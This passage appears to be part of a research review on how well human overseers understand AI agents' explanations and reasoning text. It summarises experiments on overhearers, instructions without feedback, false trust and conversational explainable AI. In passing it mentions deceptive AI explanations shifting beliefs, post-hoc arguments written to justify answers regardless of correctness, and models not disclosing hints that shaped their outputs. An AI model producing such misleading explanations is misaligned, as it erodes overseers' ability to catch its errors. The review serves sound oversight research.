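If grounding theory is right, a deputy who reads the transcript of the manager's chat should understand less of it than the manager did. Schober and Clark (1989) tested a spoken version of this prediction in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers*. One person told another, the addressee, how to arrange a set of unusual figures. A third, the overhearer, heard every word and tried to arrange them too, but could not speak. All three were strangers, so the addressee had no history with the speaker to draw on. Addressees still arranged the figures more accurately than overhearers did.

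The theory attributes the gap to the speaker keeping track of the addressee's understanding but not the overhearer's. Once the addressee recognises a figure as "the ice skater", the speaker moves on, whether or not the overhearer can see an ice skater in it. In *Interaction in dialogue*, Catchpole (2006) raises the rival possibility that addressees may do better simply because somebody is talking to them, whatever they say back. In that case, a message addressed to the manager would help her even if she couldn't answer it.

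In a later experiment, Fox Tree (1999) found that overhearers identified abstract figures more accurately after listening to a dialogue than after listening to a monologue, and Catchpole replicated this. Fox Tree suggested two reasons. Two speakers may offer two ways of seeing a figure, with one calling it a chicken and the other an ice skater. Dialogue also contains more discourse markers, words such as "oh" and "well" that show how one remark relates to the last.

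For the clinic, this suggests that the manager should forward her whole chat to the deputy, not just the agent's original message. He would then read her exchange about Sundays, which helps if he also thinks that 24 hours means a working day, but not if he is confused about something she never raised.

### Instructions with and without a reply

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured how much it helps when the listener can reply. They put 76 Stanford students into pairs. In each pair, one student, the director, looked at a Lego model that the other, the builder, couldn't see, and told the builder how to copy it. Each pair made ten models of six to eight large blocks, none of which resembled a familiar object.

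In fourteen pairs, the director could see the builder's blocks. In another fourteen, a low barrier hid the blocks, so the director had to rely on what the builder said. In the last ten, the director recorded the instructions and the builder later worked from the tape.

| | Blocks visible | Blocks hidden | Recorded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 245 seconds |
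| Models with an error | 4% | 5% | 39% |
| Blocks with an error | 0.6% | 0.8% | 12.5% |

When the director could not see the blocks, pairs took longer and used about twice as many words, but they were almost as accurate. On the one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, these pairs spent 21% of their time checking that a block was in the right place, compared with 5% when the director could see it. With the blocks in view, a builder could hold one over a likely spot and wait, and the director would often change a sentence halfway through in response. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

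Preventing builders from replying at all was much more damaging. They got more than a third of the models wrong, even though they could pause and rewind the tape as often as they liked, roughly as a reader can with a written explanation. The recordings were intended for these builders, so being the intended audience is not enough by itself to ensure understanding.

Results varied widely among the pairs using recordings, from two models wrong to all ten. The best of these pairs was only as accurate as the worst pair that could talk with the blocks hidden. Clark and Krych gave the worst set of recorded instructions to a second builder, who got nine models wrong instead of ten. This was only one set, but it suggests that the instructions caused the errors and that a more careful listener wouldn't have avoided them.

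The design probably exaggerates the value of replying during an instruction, because it removed two kinds of feedback at once. When pairs could talk, the experimenter also showed them any mistakes after each model. Directors who recorded their instructions never learned how their builder had done, so some of the 39% may come from directors who repeated a bad habit ten times. An agent that receives only clicks is in the same position as these directors, so the combined effect may be the relevant one for oversight, but it doesn't show how much conversation alone adds.

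In *The Effects of Interaction on Spoken Discourse*, Oviatt and Cohen looked more closely at what speakers do when nobody answers. They analysed sessions in which people who had practised assembling a hydraulic water pump taught novices to do it. Five pairs talked by telephone, five used an audiotape and five typed to each other on linked screens. On the telephone, a confirmation came every 5.6 seconds, and the pairs spent 18% of their talk asking for and giving confirmations.

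The people recording tapes used about as many words as those on the telephone, but they elaborated and repeated themselves more. They often went on describing a part after they had said what to do with it. One told the novice to take a clear L-shaped tube, then mentioned "another tube", then described an L-shaped tube that had a big base, so the novice had to work out how many tubes there were. Oviatt and Cohen think that without confirmations, the speakers couldn't tell when a description was good enough, so they kept adding to it.

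Novices with tapes took longer to build the pump, and those whose instructors elaborated most tended to be the slowest. With so few pairs, the size of that relationship is uncertain, and the instructors who elaborated most may also have been worse at explaining. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an agent can make up for the lack of questions by writing a longer message. If the clinic agent had tried to prevent every possible confusion about cancelled slots, the sentence about 24 hours would have been harder to find.

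Novices who typed back and forth took about three times as long on average as those who received spoken instructions by either route. Even when a medium allows replies, it can be very slow if replying is laborious. An AI agent writes almost instantly, but the overseer still has to type her questions.

### Partners who wrongly think they have succeeded

A chance to reply helps only if one partner suspects a misunderstanding. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested whether speakers can tell when they have been misunderstood. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, 40 speakers each read 16 ambiguous sentences to a listener, trying to convey one particular meaning of each. In "Angela killed the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man could have the gun. After each sentence, the speaker turned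 away so as not to see the listener's face, then estimated whether the listener had understood.

Speakers thought they had conveyed the intended meaning 72% of the time, but listeners picked it only 61% of the time. The speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous. They seem to have trusted their intonation too much, since they overestimated themselves more when the ambiguity was in the grammar than when it was in a single word, where intonation can't help.

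The Chicago Maroon and Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, both report a more alarming figure from this study, that speakers who thought they had been understood were wrong 46% of the time. That doesn't fit the other numbers. The figures would fit, and give the reported 72%, if speakers thought they had been understood on 46% of the sentences that listeners *misunderstood* and doubted it on 12% of those that listeners understood. On this reading, speakers who thought they had been understood were wrong about one time in four.

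Keysar and Henly also played the recordings to 37 people who knew what each speaker had meant. These observers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, which is slightly too low. Knowing the intended meaning therefore can't be the whole reason for the speakers' optimism. Keysar attributes it partly to the mental effort of speaking, which leaves less attention for judging the result. There is no particular reason to expect the same cause in a language model, so the experiment is little evidence of whether an agent will overrate its own clarity. It is more relevant to the manager when she gives instructions. She is the speaker when she asks for "the same rule" in the physiotherapy bookings, and she will tend to think her meaning is plainer than it is.

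The listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood a sentence as when they had understood it, which is more worrying for oversight. If the same is true of overseers, a manager who sincerely types "looks good" has told the agent almost nothing about whether she understood its explanation.

Later experiments found larger errors. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes one in which Chinese listeners thought they had identified 85% of a speaker's intended meanings, 41 percentage points more than they had. The speakers also overestimated how well they were understood, by 26 points. American listeners who didn't know Chinese overestimated their understanding to a similar degree when they heard recordings of the same speakers.

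In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of a Chinese dialect. Partial familiarity apparently raised their confidence more than their comprehension. Reasoning text might have a similar effect on someone like the clinic manager, because it consists mostly of ordinary words, some with technical meanings she doesn't know. This is an analogy that still needs testing on people who read such text.

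These tasks gave listeners little chance to discover a mistake, because nobody could ask a question. Mistakes should be easier to discover in an ongoing conversation, since on Clark and Schaefer's account an irrelevant reply exposes a misunderstanding. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, tested this by disrupting online chats. Two pairs of students chatted at the same time, each pair about its own cartoon of five famous people. Four times in 15 minutes, the software swapped everyone's partner for 30 seconds without notice, so a student discussing one cartoon would receive messages about people who weren't in it.

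Afterwards, the students learned that half of the participants had received messages meant for someone else, and they could win $3 by guessing correctly whether they had. In the first study, the pairs had to find differences in colouring between their two copies of a cartoon, and 11 of 19 students realised that they had received someone else's messages. In the second, they discussed which of the famous people they would like to spend a day with, and 10 of 15 realised. These counts leave out six students whose guesses contradicted everything else they reported about the chat. Twenty students and professors who heard a description of such a mix-up had all predicted that the partner would notice.

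Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. When Galantucci and Roberts ran the same chats without any swaps, 6 of 20 students still thought they had received stray messages. The samples are too small for a precise detection rate, and a student who was puzzled at the time may have dismissed the confusion by the end. But the swaps were mostly obvious in the transcripts. Four judges who knew what to look for missed only 1 of the 20 altered transcripts from the first study and 4 of the 20 from the second. Of the 26 students whose chats contained blatant signs of a swap and whose transcripts the judges had classified correctly, 8 failed to notice.

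Galantucci and Roberts suggest that people expect a partner's remarks to be relevant, and so explain away the ones that aren't. An overseer could do the same with an AI's answer. If the manager asks about weekends and the agent replies about late cancellations, she may find a way to read the reply as an answer. The judges' success suggests that it would partly help to have somebody read the exchange specifically to look for replies that don't fit. This is consistent with the overhearer experiment, because the judges had to spot a break in the conversation, which is much easier than understanding everything the partners meant.

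### How far the results apply to overseers

Someone who reads an agent's reasoning text is much like an overhearer, because the model doesn't adjust the text if she gets lost. She may be worse off than Schober and Clark's overhearers, who at least heard another person ask questions. The agent's final message is more like the Lego recording, since it is meant for her and she can go back over it, but she can't interrupt.

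The recording is a harsh comparison, though, because the directors improvised aloud, whereas an agent can revise a message before sending it. Clark and Krych point out that reporters and novelists are understood without immediate feedback, apparently because they have learned to write and revise for readers. A language model has also had plenty of training in writing, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size, and 39% is not a good estimate of how often overseers will misread a message.

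The Lego task also made misunderstanding unusually easy to detect. Each block was either in the right place or not, so a director who could see the table could check the builder's understanding after every placement. The manager's idea of a booking rule shows only when she acts on it or describes it, so a typed chat about the rule would probably leave more errors than the Lego pairs made with the blocks hidden, when they got 5% of models wrong. The test calendar in the shared workspace would be the closest equivalent to a visible table, provided that the manager predicted where a cancelled slot would go before the program moved it.

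The Lego partners were students at the same university, and they already shared nearly all the vocabulary they needed. The theory isn't limited to equals, since Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark cite studies that confirmed its predictions for partners with different expertise and different goals. But a builder who asks which yellow block the director means can immediately use the answer, while the manager can ask a good question about the code and get a reply she can't judge.

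The biggest difference is what counts as success. The Lego director had the correct model and every reason to describe it honestly, so a builder succeeded by doing exactly what the director meant. Conversation clearly helps people follow an honest partner's instructions, but it may not help them find mistakes in those instructions, as an overseer must. Researchers could test this with Lego by giving some directors a faulty model, telling the builders what the finished object has to do, and counting how many builders challenge the instructions.

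## Experiments in which people read an AI's explanation once

An overseer reads a model's reasoning text much as an overhearer would. One way to test what she has understood is to ask her which earlier sentence led the model to write a later one. In 2025, researchers asked 80 people 50 such questions each, with four options per question. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%.

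### Which sentence led to which

To mark the answers, the researchers needed to know which earlier sentences each sentence depended on. They took reasoning texts that two freely downloadable models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written while solving grade-school maths problems, and split them into sentences. They then deleted one sentence that came before a target sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target again. They switched off the model's randomness, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another model scored how similar the old and new versions were in meaning, and if they differed a lot, the deleted sentence counted as crucial. Each question offered one crucial sentence and three whose deletion had made little difference. As a hint, participants also saw how the target began when the crucial sentence was missing.

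In one problem, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that. DeepSeek-R1 works out that the cheaper glasses cost $3, a pair costs $8 and eight pairs cost $64. It then writes, "Wait, is that right?" At least half the participants traced this question to the step where the model calculates 60% of $5, which would be a sensible thing to double-check. The correct answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model went straight to stating the total cost.

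The mistake is understandable, because "Okay, let's see" contributes nothing to the argument. A reader could follow every step from $5 to $64 and still get the question wrong. Another problem says that Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. For the step where the model multiplies 4 by 20, most readers picked the sentence about Charleston, but the crucial one was "Seattle has 20 sheep." The multiplication needs both facts, and the text states each twice, so deleting either sentence removed no information. The deletion changed what the model wrote next, but the model may well have reached the same total another way.

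The method also can't distinguish a strong dependence from a fragile one. If two next sentences are almost equally likely, a trivial deletion can switch the model from one to the other. So the 29% score is weak evidence about uptake, but better evidence that people can't reconstruct the process behind a text by reading it. Their errors weren't just noise. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's, slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that they chose wrong sentences because those fit a plausible story about the reasoning. Neither a scientific background nor extra time on a question helped.

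Pooling the participants' answers didn't make them reliable either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. The paper's detailed results give the majority's accuracy on these questions as 40%, but its abstract gives 42%. The 40% figure is probably right, since it equals 10 out of 25 and no whole number of questions out of 25 gives 42%. Several reviewers may therefore agree on how an AI reached its answer and all be wrong.

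*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a reason why an empty phrase might matter. It argues that reasoning text stores intermediate results for the model's own use, and that what the words mean to a human can be incidental to that function. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows how little that meaning can matter in very small models. After training on reasoning texts from unrelated problems, the models still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, but never wrote a valid line of reasoning. The paper cautions that a model may still have done useful reasoning internally when its text is invalid. In larger models, however, the text does affect the output. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into the reasoning of three such models reliably changed their answers.

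### Accepting a wrong answer

Often an overseer only needs to know whether to accept an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how well explanations help readers decide this when they can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed each one eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong.

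Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

A group of 25 people saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments both for and against it. The table gives the results, and its last column shows what false trust would be if the AI were wrong only 10% of the time, assuming people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

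| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust, half wrong | False trust, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 7.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 7.9% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 8.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 7.1% |

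In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, although they write that reasoning text and one-sided arguments significantly increased it compared with showing no explanation. They attribute the high false trust to readers' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones unaided. This implies that the explanations helped a little, and people who saw the reasoning text did accept about 15 more of every 100 right answers and no more of the wrong ones.

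The one-sided argument is the only explanation that fits the paper's warning, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that increase could easily be chance. So could the seven-point drop for two-sided arguments, which Palod and colleagues recommend.

The false-trust rates are high mostly because of the design. When an AI is wrong half the time, people who can't check its answers will accept many wrong ones. The ranking of the explanations depends less on the design. The odds that an accepted answer is wrong equal the odds that any answer is wrong, multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rate for wrong answers to the acceptance rate for right ones. Only that ratio differs between explanations, so changing the share of wrong answers changes every false-trust rate but not their order.

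Overall accuracy is less stable because it depends on how often the AI is wrong, so an experimenter's choice of error rate can decide which explanation scores higher. When half the answers were wrong, readers of the reasoning text and readers of two-sided arguments both judged 60.4% of answers correctly. If a tenth were wrong, the same acceptance rates would give 72% for the reasoning text and 66% for two-sided arguments, because readers of the reasoning text accept more answers. In practice, people would probably also learn that the AI is usually right and accept even more answers, including wrong ones.

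After each problem, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning texts. Yet a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided arguments. It had received the problem and the answer, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct whether or not it was, and had no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached it. Some participants may have thought the question was about the argument for the answer, which would make their ratings more reasonable. But in that case they didn't distinguish the argument from the model's process, and a clinic manager who reads an agent's tidy message is unlikely to either.

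Participants judged answers more accurately when they said that the reasoning text hadn't helped. In those cases they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly, compared with 86.7% and 55.8% when they said that it had helped. Wrong answers may have come with messier reasoning, which readers rightly took as a bad sign. A polished argument written afterwards would hide that sign. *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (MIT Media Lab, 2025) reports a related risk from a randomised trial, in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did.

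### Finding a flaw in the reasoning

An overseer can also check an AI's reasoning, which matters when the AI reaches an acceptable answer for a bad reason. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one AI-written text each, containing reasoning about an everyday moral situation. Each text discussed a photograph and a short description, then gave a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some texts sound and planted errors in others by deleting an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether their text contained a factual or logical error.

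Half of the verdicts matched the label in the collection the situations came from, and half contradicted it. The table shows how often readers reported an error.

| Text | All verdicts | Verdict matches label | Verdict contradicts label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

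Omissions were clearly the hardest to detect. A reader can point to a contradiction, but to notice an omission she has to know what should be there. The clinic agent's message, for example, left out what happens when a patient on the waiting list ignores the text. Nothing in the message was wrong, so the manager could have reread it several times without finding the gap.

But the 39.4% figure may be too pessimistic. Park and colleagues deleted steps that a model had judged important, and some readers may have noticed a missing step but not minded because they found it too obvious to mention, as people often do in conversation. The same doubt applies to the finding that omissions are the most common flaw in real reasoning texts, appearing in roughly 56–68% of those that six models wrote, because a model labelled those texts using the same definition.

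Readers also reported more errors when they presumably disliked the verdict. They reported errors in 27% of sound texts whose verdict differed from the label, but in only 4% of those whose verdict matched it. They weren't much better at telling good reasoning from bad, though. They flagged contradictory texts 51 percentage points more often than sound ones when the verdict matched the label, and 55 points more often when it didn't. For omissions, the gap shrank from 27 points to 21. An overseer who agrees with an AI's conclusion may therefore accept flawed reasoning, and one who disagrees may object to sound reasoning.

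A confident tone also made readers less critical. When Park and colleagues added phrases such as "without doubt", the share of readers reporting an error fell from 47.0% to 40.5%, while agreement and trust barely changed. These averages appear to include texts without errors, so part of the fall may be a welcome drop in false alarms.

Readers did far better in an experiment with more concrete errors. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, and planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions. Fifty people then looked for the errors. With plain step-by-step text, they found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions. With a format that sets out a plan and then carries it out, they found the faulty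 step only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct solutions. Yet 26% liked this format best, compared with 22% for the plain text.

The samples are small. Each participant judged each format once, either with or without an error, so the false-alarm rates probably come from 2 of 26 people and 5 of 26. The difference in finding errors is too large to dismiss because of sample size. It suggests that headings and plans can make reasoning look organised without making it easier to check. Another format, which breaks the problem into smaller questions, did nearly as well as plain text at exposing errors (90.5%) but produced the most false alarms (20.8%). Participants still chose it most often as the best format for critical evaluation.

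Lim and colleagues also asked people which step led most directly to the answer, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Plain text scored 0.30, and no format scored above 0.37. People can evidently find a wrong sum without agreeing on which step the solution depends on most, which fits the poor scores in the causal-step test. The people interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described looking at different parts of a reasoning text, such as the initial plan, the main results or signs of repetition, and many found the texts too long to form a coherent picture. In *ReTrace*, Felder and Miller (2025) found that readers understood interactive displays of such texts more accurately than the raw versions.

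### When the overseer knows something the AI doesn't

The clinic manager knew that reception fills weekend cancellations, and the agent didn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested a similar situation with a hiring task. The 752 participants decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, based on ratings and ten past decisions. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. They knew the AI couldn't see this rating.

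Participants made their own decision about each candidate before they saw the AI's recommendation, then made a final one. For the 20 candidates with the extra rating, the final decisions of those who saw only the recommendation agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time. This rose to 81.3% with a paragraph of reasoning and 81.7% with a longer version, so the added length made almost no difference. The effect of explanations is consistent but modest, at less than one extra agreement over 20 candidates.

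People saw edited versions of the model's reasoning rather than its raw text. For the longer version, a model rewrote the original as three reasons supporting the final decision, with instructions to sound as if it were working things out in the moment. The shorter version gave only one line. Any doubts in the original were therefore likely to disappear, the kind of loss that Li and colleagues warned about. The experiment shows how people respond to polished reasoning that looks live, and raw reasoning with its hesitations might persuade them less.

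Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people use less of their own knowledge. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points among participants who saw no reasoning, but by only 15.0 points among those who saw the longer version. However, displayed reasoning had already made decisions about the first 20 candidates slightly more accurate, because the AI was better than people when both had the same information. The gain was therefore smaller partly because these participants started out more accurate, and their final decisions may not have been three points worse. The increase in agreement is a firmer result and more relevant to the manager, whose knowledge of weekends helps only if she uses it to overrule a sensible-sounding message.

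### Where explanations clearly helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found much larger benefits. They gave each of 80 science and engineering students ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, which were right for six of the ten questions. Students who saw only the answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5%, above the 60% they would have scored by copying the AI every time.

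Greater trust alone can't explain that score. Students with the explanation agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% for those without it. But they also found the right answer more often when the AI was wrong (47.5% compared with 27.5%), which should have happened less often if the explanation had only made the AI more persuasive. Showing the model's stated probability for each option gave no benefit (47.0%), and explanations adapted from a commercial preparation guide gave a smaller benefit (55.5%).

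The students' ratings of their own understanding followed the same order as their scores. On a five-point scale, they rated it 4.40 with ChatGPT-5's explanations, 3.85 with the guide's and 3.26 with the probabilities. This is the best evidence among these experiments that an explanation read once can improve both judgment and the feeling of understanding.

The size of the benefit is uncertain, partly because each group had only 20 students. Many of them were also probably reading dense English arguments in a second language, since the researchers recruited them through university mailing lists and paid them in Israeli shekels. The students said their English was good enough, but nobody tested it. An explanation that restates each option in a sentence or two could help such readers with the language as well as the logic.

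Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it. Half of the explanations were verbal, and half were heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the model. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer. After the explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

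### Why the results differ

The share of wrong answers differed too little between the studies to explain much of the disagreement. Cohen and colleagues used 40% for both the law-school questions and a second, larger puzzle experiment, and Palod and colleagues used 50%. In the larger puzzle experiment, verbal explanations again brought no significant gain over the AI's answer alone.

The results more likely depend on whether readers could check what they were told. A law-school question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each claim in the explanation with the passage. Readers can also check arithmetic, and those in Lim and colleagues' experiment found nearly all the planted errors in plain-text explanations. The entrance-exam problems required physics and chemistry that readers didn't know. The moral situations had no agreed answer to check against, and in the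 puzzles readers had to translate sentences back into shapes. This account fits the results fairly well, but no experiment varied only how easily readers could check the explanation. The experiments with puzzles and law-school questions also used different AI models.

The experiments also used different kinds of explanation. Cohen and colleagues' prompt for the law-school questions asked ChatGPT-5 to describe all four options and how each related to the argument, so students saw a sentence or two about the right answer even when the AI had chosen a wrong one. The puzzle explanations and the one-sided arguments in the false-trust experiment gave reasons only for the AI's choice. Describing the alternatives may be why the results differed, as Miller's work on contrastive explanation would suggest. Repeating the law-school experiment with explanations of only the chosen option would be a simple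 test. If accuracy fell back towards 48.5%, an agent like the clinic's would do better to explain why it had rejected 48 hours than to add more reasons for choosing 24.

The experiments also measured different abilities. A law student who corrects ChatGPT-5 has understood the question, but she may not know why the model chose the wrong option, and she might do no better than anyone else on the causal-step test. She doesn't need to if her only task is to get this answer right. The clinic manager, however, needs to predict what her agent would do at the sister clinic, and accepting or rejecting answers doesn't measure that ability. None of the main outcomes required readers to restate the explanation, so a reader who misunderstood it but accepted a right answer would have counted as a success.

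Readers' ratings of their own understanding don't reliably show whether they understood an explanation. In the larger puzzle experiment, students who saw verbal explanations rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.40 on the law-school questions. But when the AI was wrong, they found the right answer only 16.2% of the time. If the clinic's manager rated her understanding of the agent's message at 4 out of 5, she might or might not have understood it.

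## Experiments comparing interactive with one-shot explanation

None of the readers in those experiments could ask the AI a question. Other researchers have tested explanations they call interactive, but they use the word for three different things. An interactive display lets the reader step through or rearrange an explanation, and responds only by showing more of the same content. A question-answering system replies to whatever the reader asks. An adaptive explainer also asks the reader questions to find out what they have understood, and adjusts the explanation to suit.

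Suppose the clinic's manager received the agent's message as a set of cards with "next" and "back" buttons. She could read the card about the 24-hour limit five times, and the software couldn't detect that she was thinking of a working day. If she could type questions, she might reveal the mistake, but only if she thought to ask about weekends. An adaptive explainer could ask her where a slot will go if a patient cancels at noon on Sunday. Grounding requires the listener to give evidence that the explainer can respond to, so it can happen with the other two systems but not with the cards.

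### Displays that the reader steps through

A display can still help people check reasoning. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 undergraduates to check AI-written solutions to grade-school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, judged whether each was correct and, if not, said which step was wrong. The formats were plain text, text with playback buttons, a program-like listing that tracked each variable, and a diagram with lines from each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

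| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text with playback buttons | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like listing | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats significantly beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. No pair of formats differed significantly in time, so those differences could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues report identical overall test statistics for accuracy, error location and time, so at least two of the three values are probably copying errors.

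Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90% in the first column, higher than any of the groups. Guessing the faulty step is much harder, since each solution had between four and seven steps. The diagram's 19-point lead in locating that step is therefore better evidence than the first column that the displays helped.

The benefit may not have come from stepping through the solution. The interactive formats also put a summary of the problem's quantities next to the explanation and gave each variable its own colour, and a printed page could include both. Structure also doesn't always make reasoning easier to check. Lim and colleagues compared several ways of laying out reasoning and found that errors were much harder to find in a format with a plan than in plain text.

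The students were also looking for mistakes in the solution, and everything they needed was on the screen, whereas the manager had misread a correct sentence. A diagram of the booking rule might have helped her notice her mistake, but only if it happened to show a weekend.

### Systems that answer questions

The largest comparison of conversational and displayed explanations is in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), where XAI means explainable AI. In the experiment, 306 people each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their decision. The AI predicted 70% of the applications correctly.

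One group saw only the prediction. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a ranking of the facts that mattered most and the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would have reversed the prediction. A third got the same explanations from a chatbot by pressing buttons for ready-made questions. For a fourth, the chatbot also commented on the three facts that the person had named as most important. The last group could type anything to an assistant built on GPT-4, which fetched the same explanations and put them into words. He and colleagues added this group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan.

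According to the paper's abstract, people understood and trusted the AI more with the conversational interface than with the dashboard. The detailed results don't support this. Neither of the chatbots with buttons differed significantly from the dashboard in perceived understanding, tested understanding or trust. The GPT-4 group scored significantly lower on the test than the other groups that received explanations.

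That test needs careful interpretation because it compared the three facts people gave as the main reasons for their own decision with the facts that had most influenced the AI. Someone who understood the AI perfectly but thought it put too much weight on income would have scored badly. But people in the GPT-4 group agreed with the AI on 89% of the applications, so most of them weren't dissenting. They accepted its conclusions while giving reasons that were less like its own, which is roughly the opposite of what an organisation wants from an overseer.

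The explanations also made people give up correct answers, as the table shows.

| Explanation | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right | Final accuracy | Average minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Chatbot that also discussed their reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
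| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

Every group with explanations relied too heavily on the AI when it was wrong, and the GPT-4 group did so significantly more than the dashboard group. Each person saw only about three wrong predictions, so the individual rates are imprecise, but that is unlikely to account for the gap between 57% and 11%. The GPT-4 group spent almost three times as long as people with no explanation but had nearly the same accuracy, and no group did as well as the AI alone.

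He and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to an illusion of understanding. That is plausible, but they infer it from people's reliance and didn't test whether each person understood less than they thought. The experiment is also a limited test of conversation, because pressing a button marked with a ready-made question is much like opening a tab on a dashboard and gives the chatbot no evidence of what the person believes. Only the GPT-4 group could say in their own words what confused them.

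In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) cite He and colleagues and two other papers as early evidence that conversation raises objective understanding and trust, but their own experiment found no such benefit. They asked 42 people to predict how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately made worse by training it on less data. The model made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. Everyone saw graphs of how each factor affected the model's prediction. During 16 practice rounds, half could also consult written questions and answers, while the others could chat with a language model that had access to the prediction model.

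Participants then had to answer without the help, which makes this a stricter test than most. Those who had used the chat answered 50% of the questions about the model's behaviour correctly, compared with 47% for those who had used the written answers and 20% expected from guessing. On questions about where the model went wrong, the chat group scored 34% and the written-answer group 31%. The chat group's own predictions were off by an average of 101 rentals and the written-answer group's by 98, compared with 121 for the model. None of the differences between the two groups was significant.

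Kruschel and colleagues expect that a much larger sample wouldn't change this result substantially. That seems too confident, because their test statistic for the questions about the model's behaviour is compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 15, and a gain of 10 points would be well worth having. They also report that people made only modest use of the help. If the participants rarely asked anything, the experiment is better evidence of whether people will use a chat than of what they learn from one.

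The written answers were also an unusually strong baseline, because Kruschel and colleagues based them partly on questions that people had often asked in earlier trials. A company that sells booking software could likewise find out what clinic managers usually misunderstand and explain it in the first message. This would work for common mistakes, such as reading "24 hours" as a working day, but not for a misunderstanding that depended on one clinic's arrangements.

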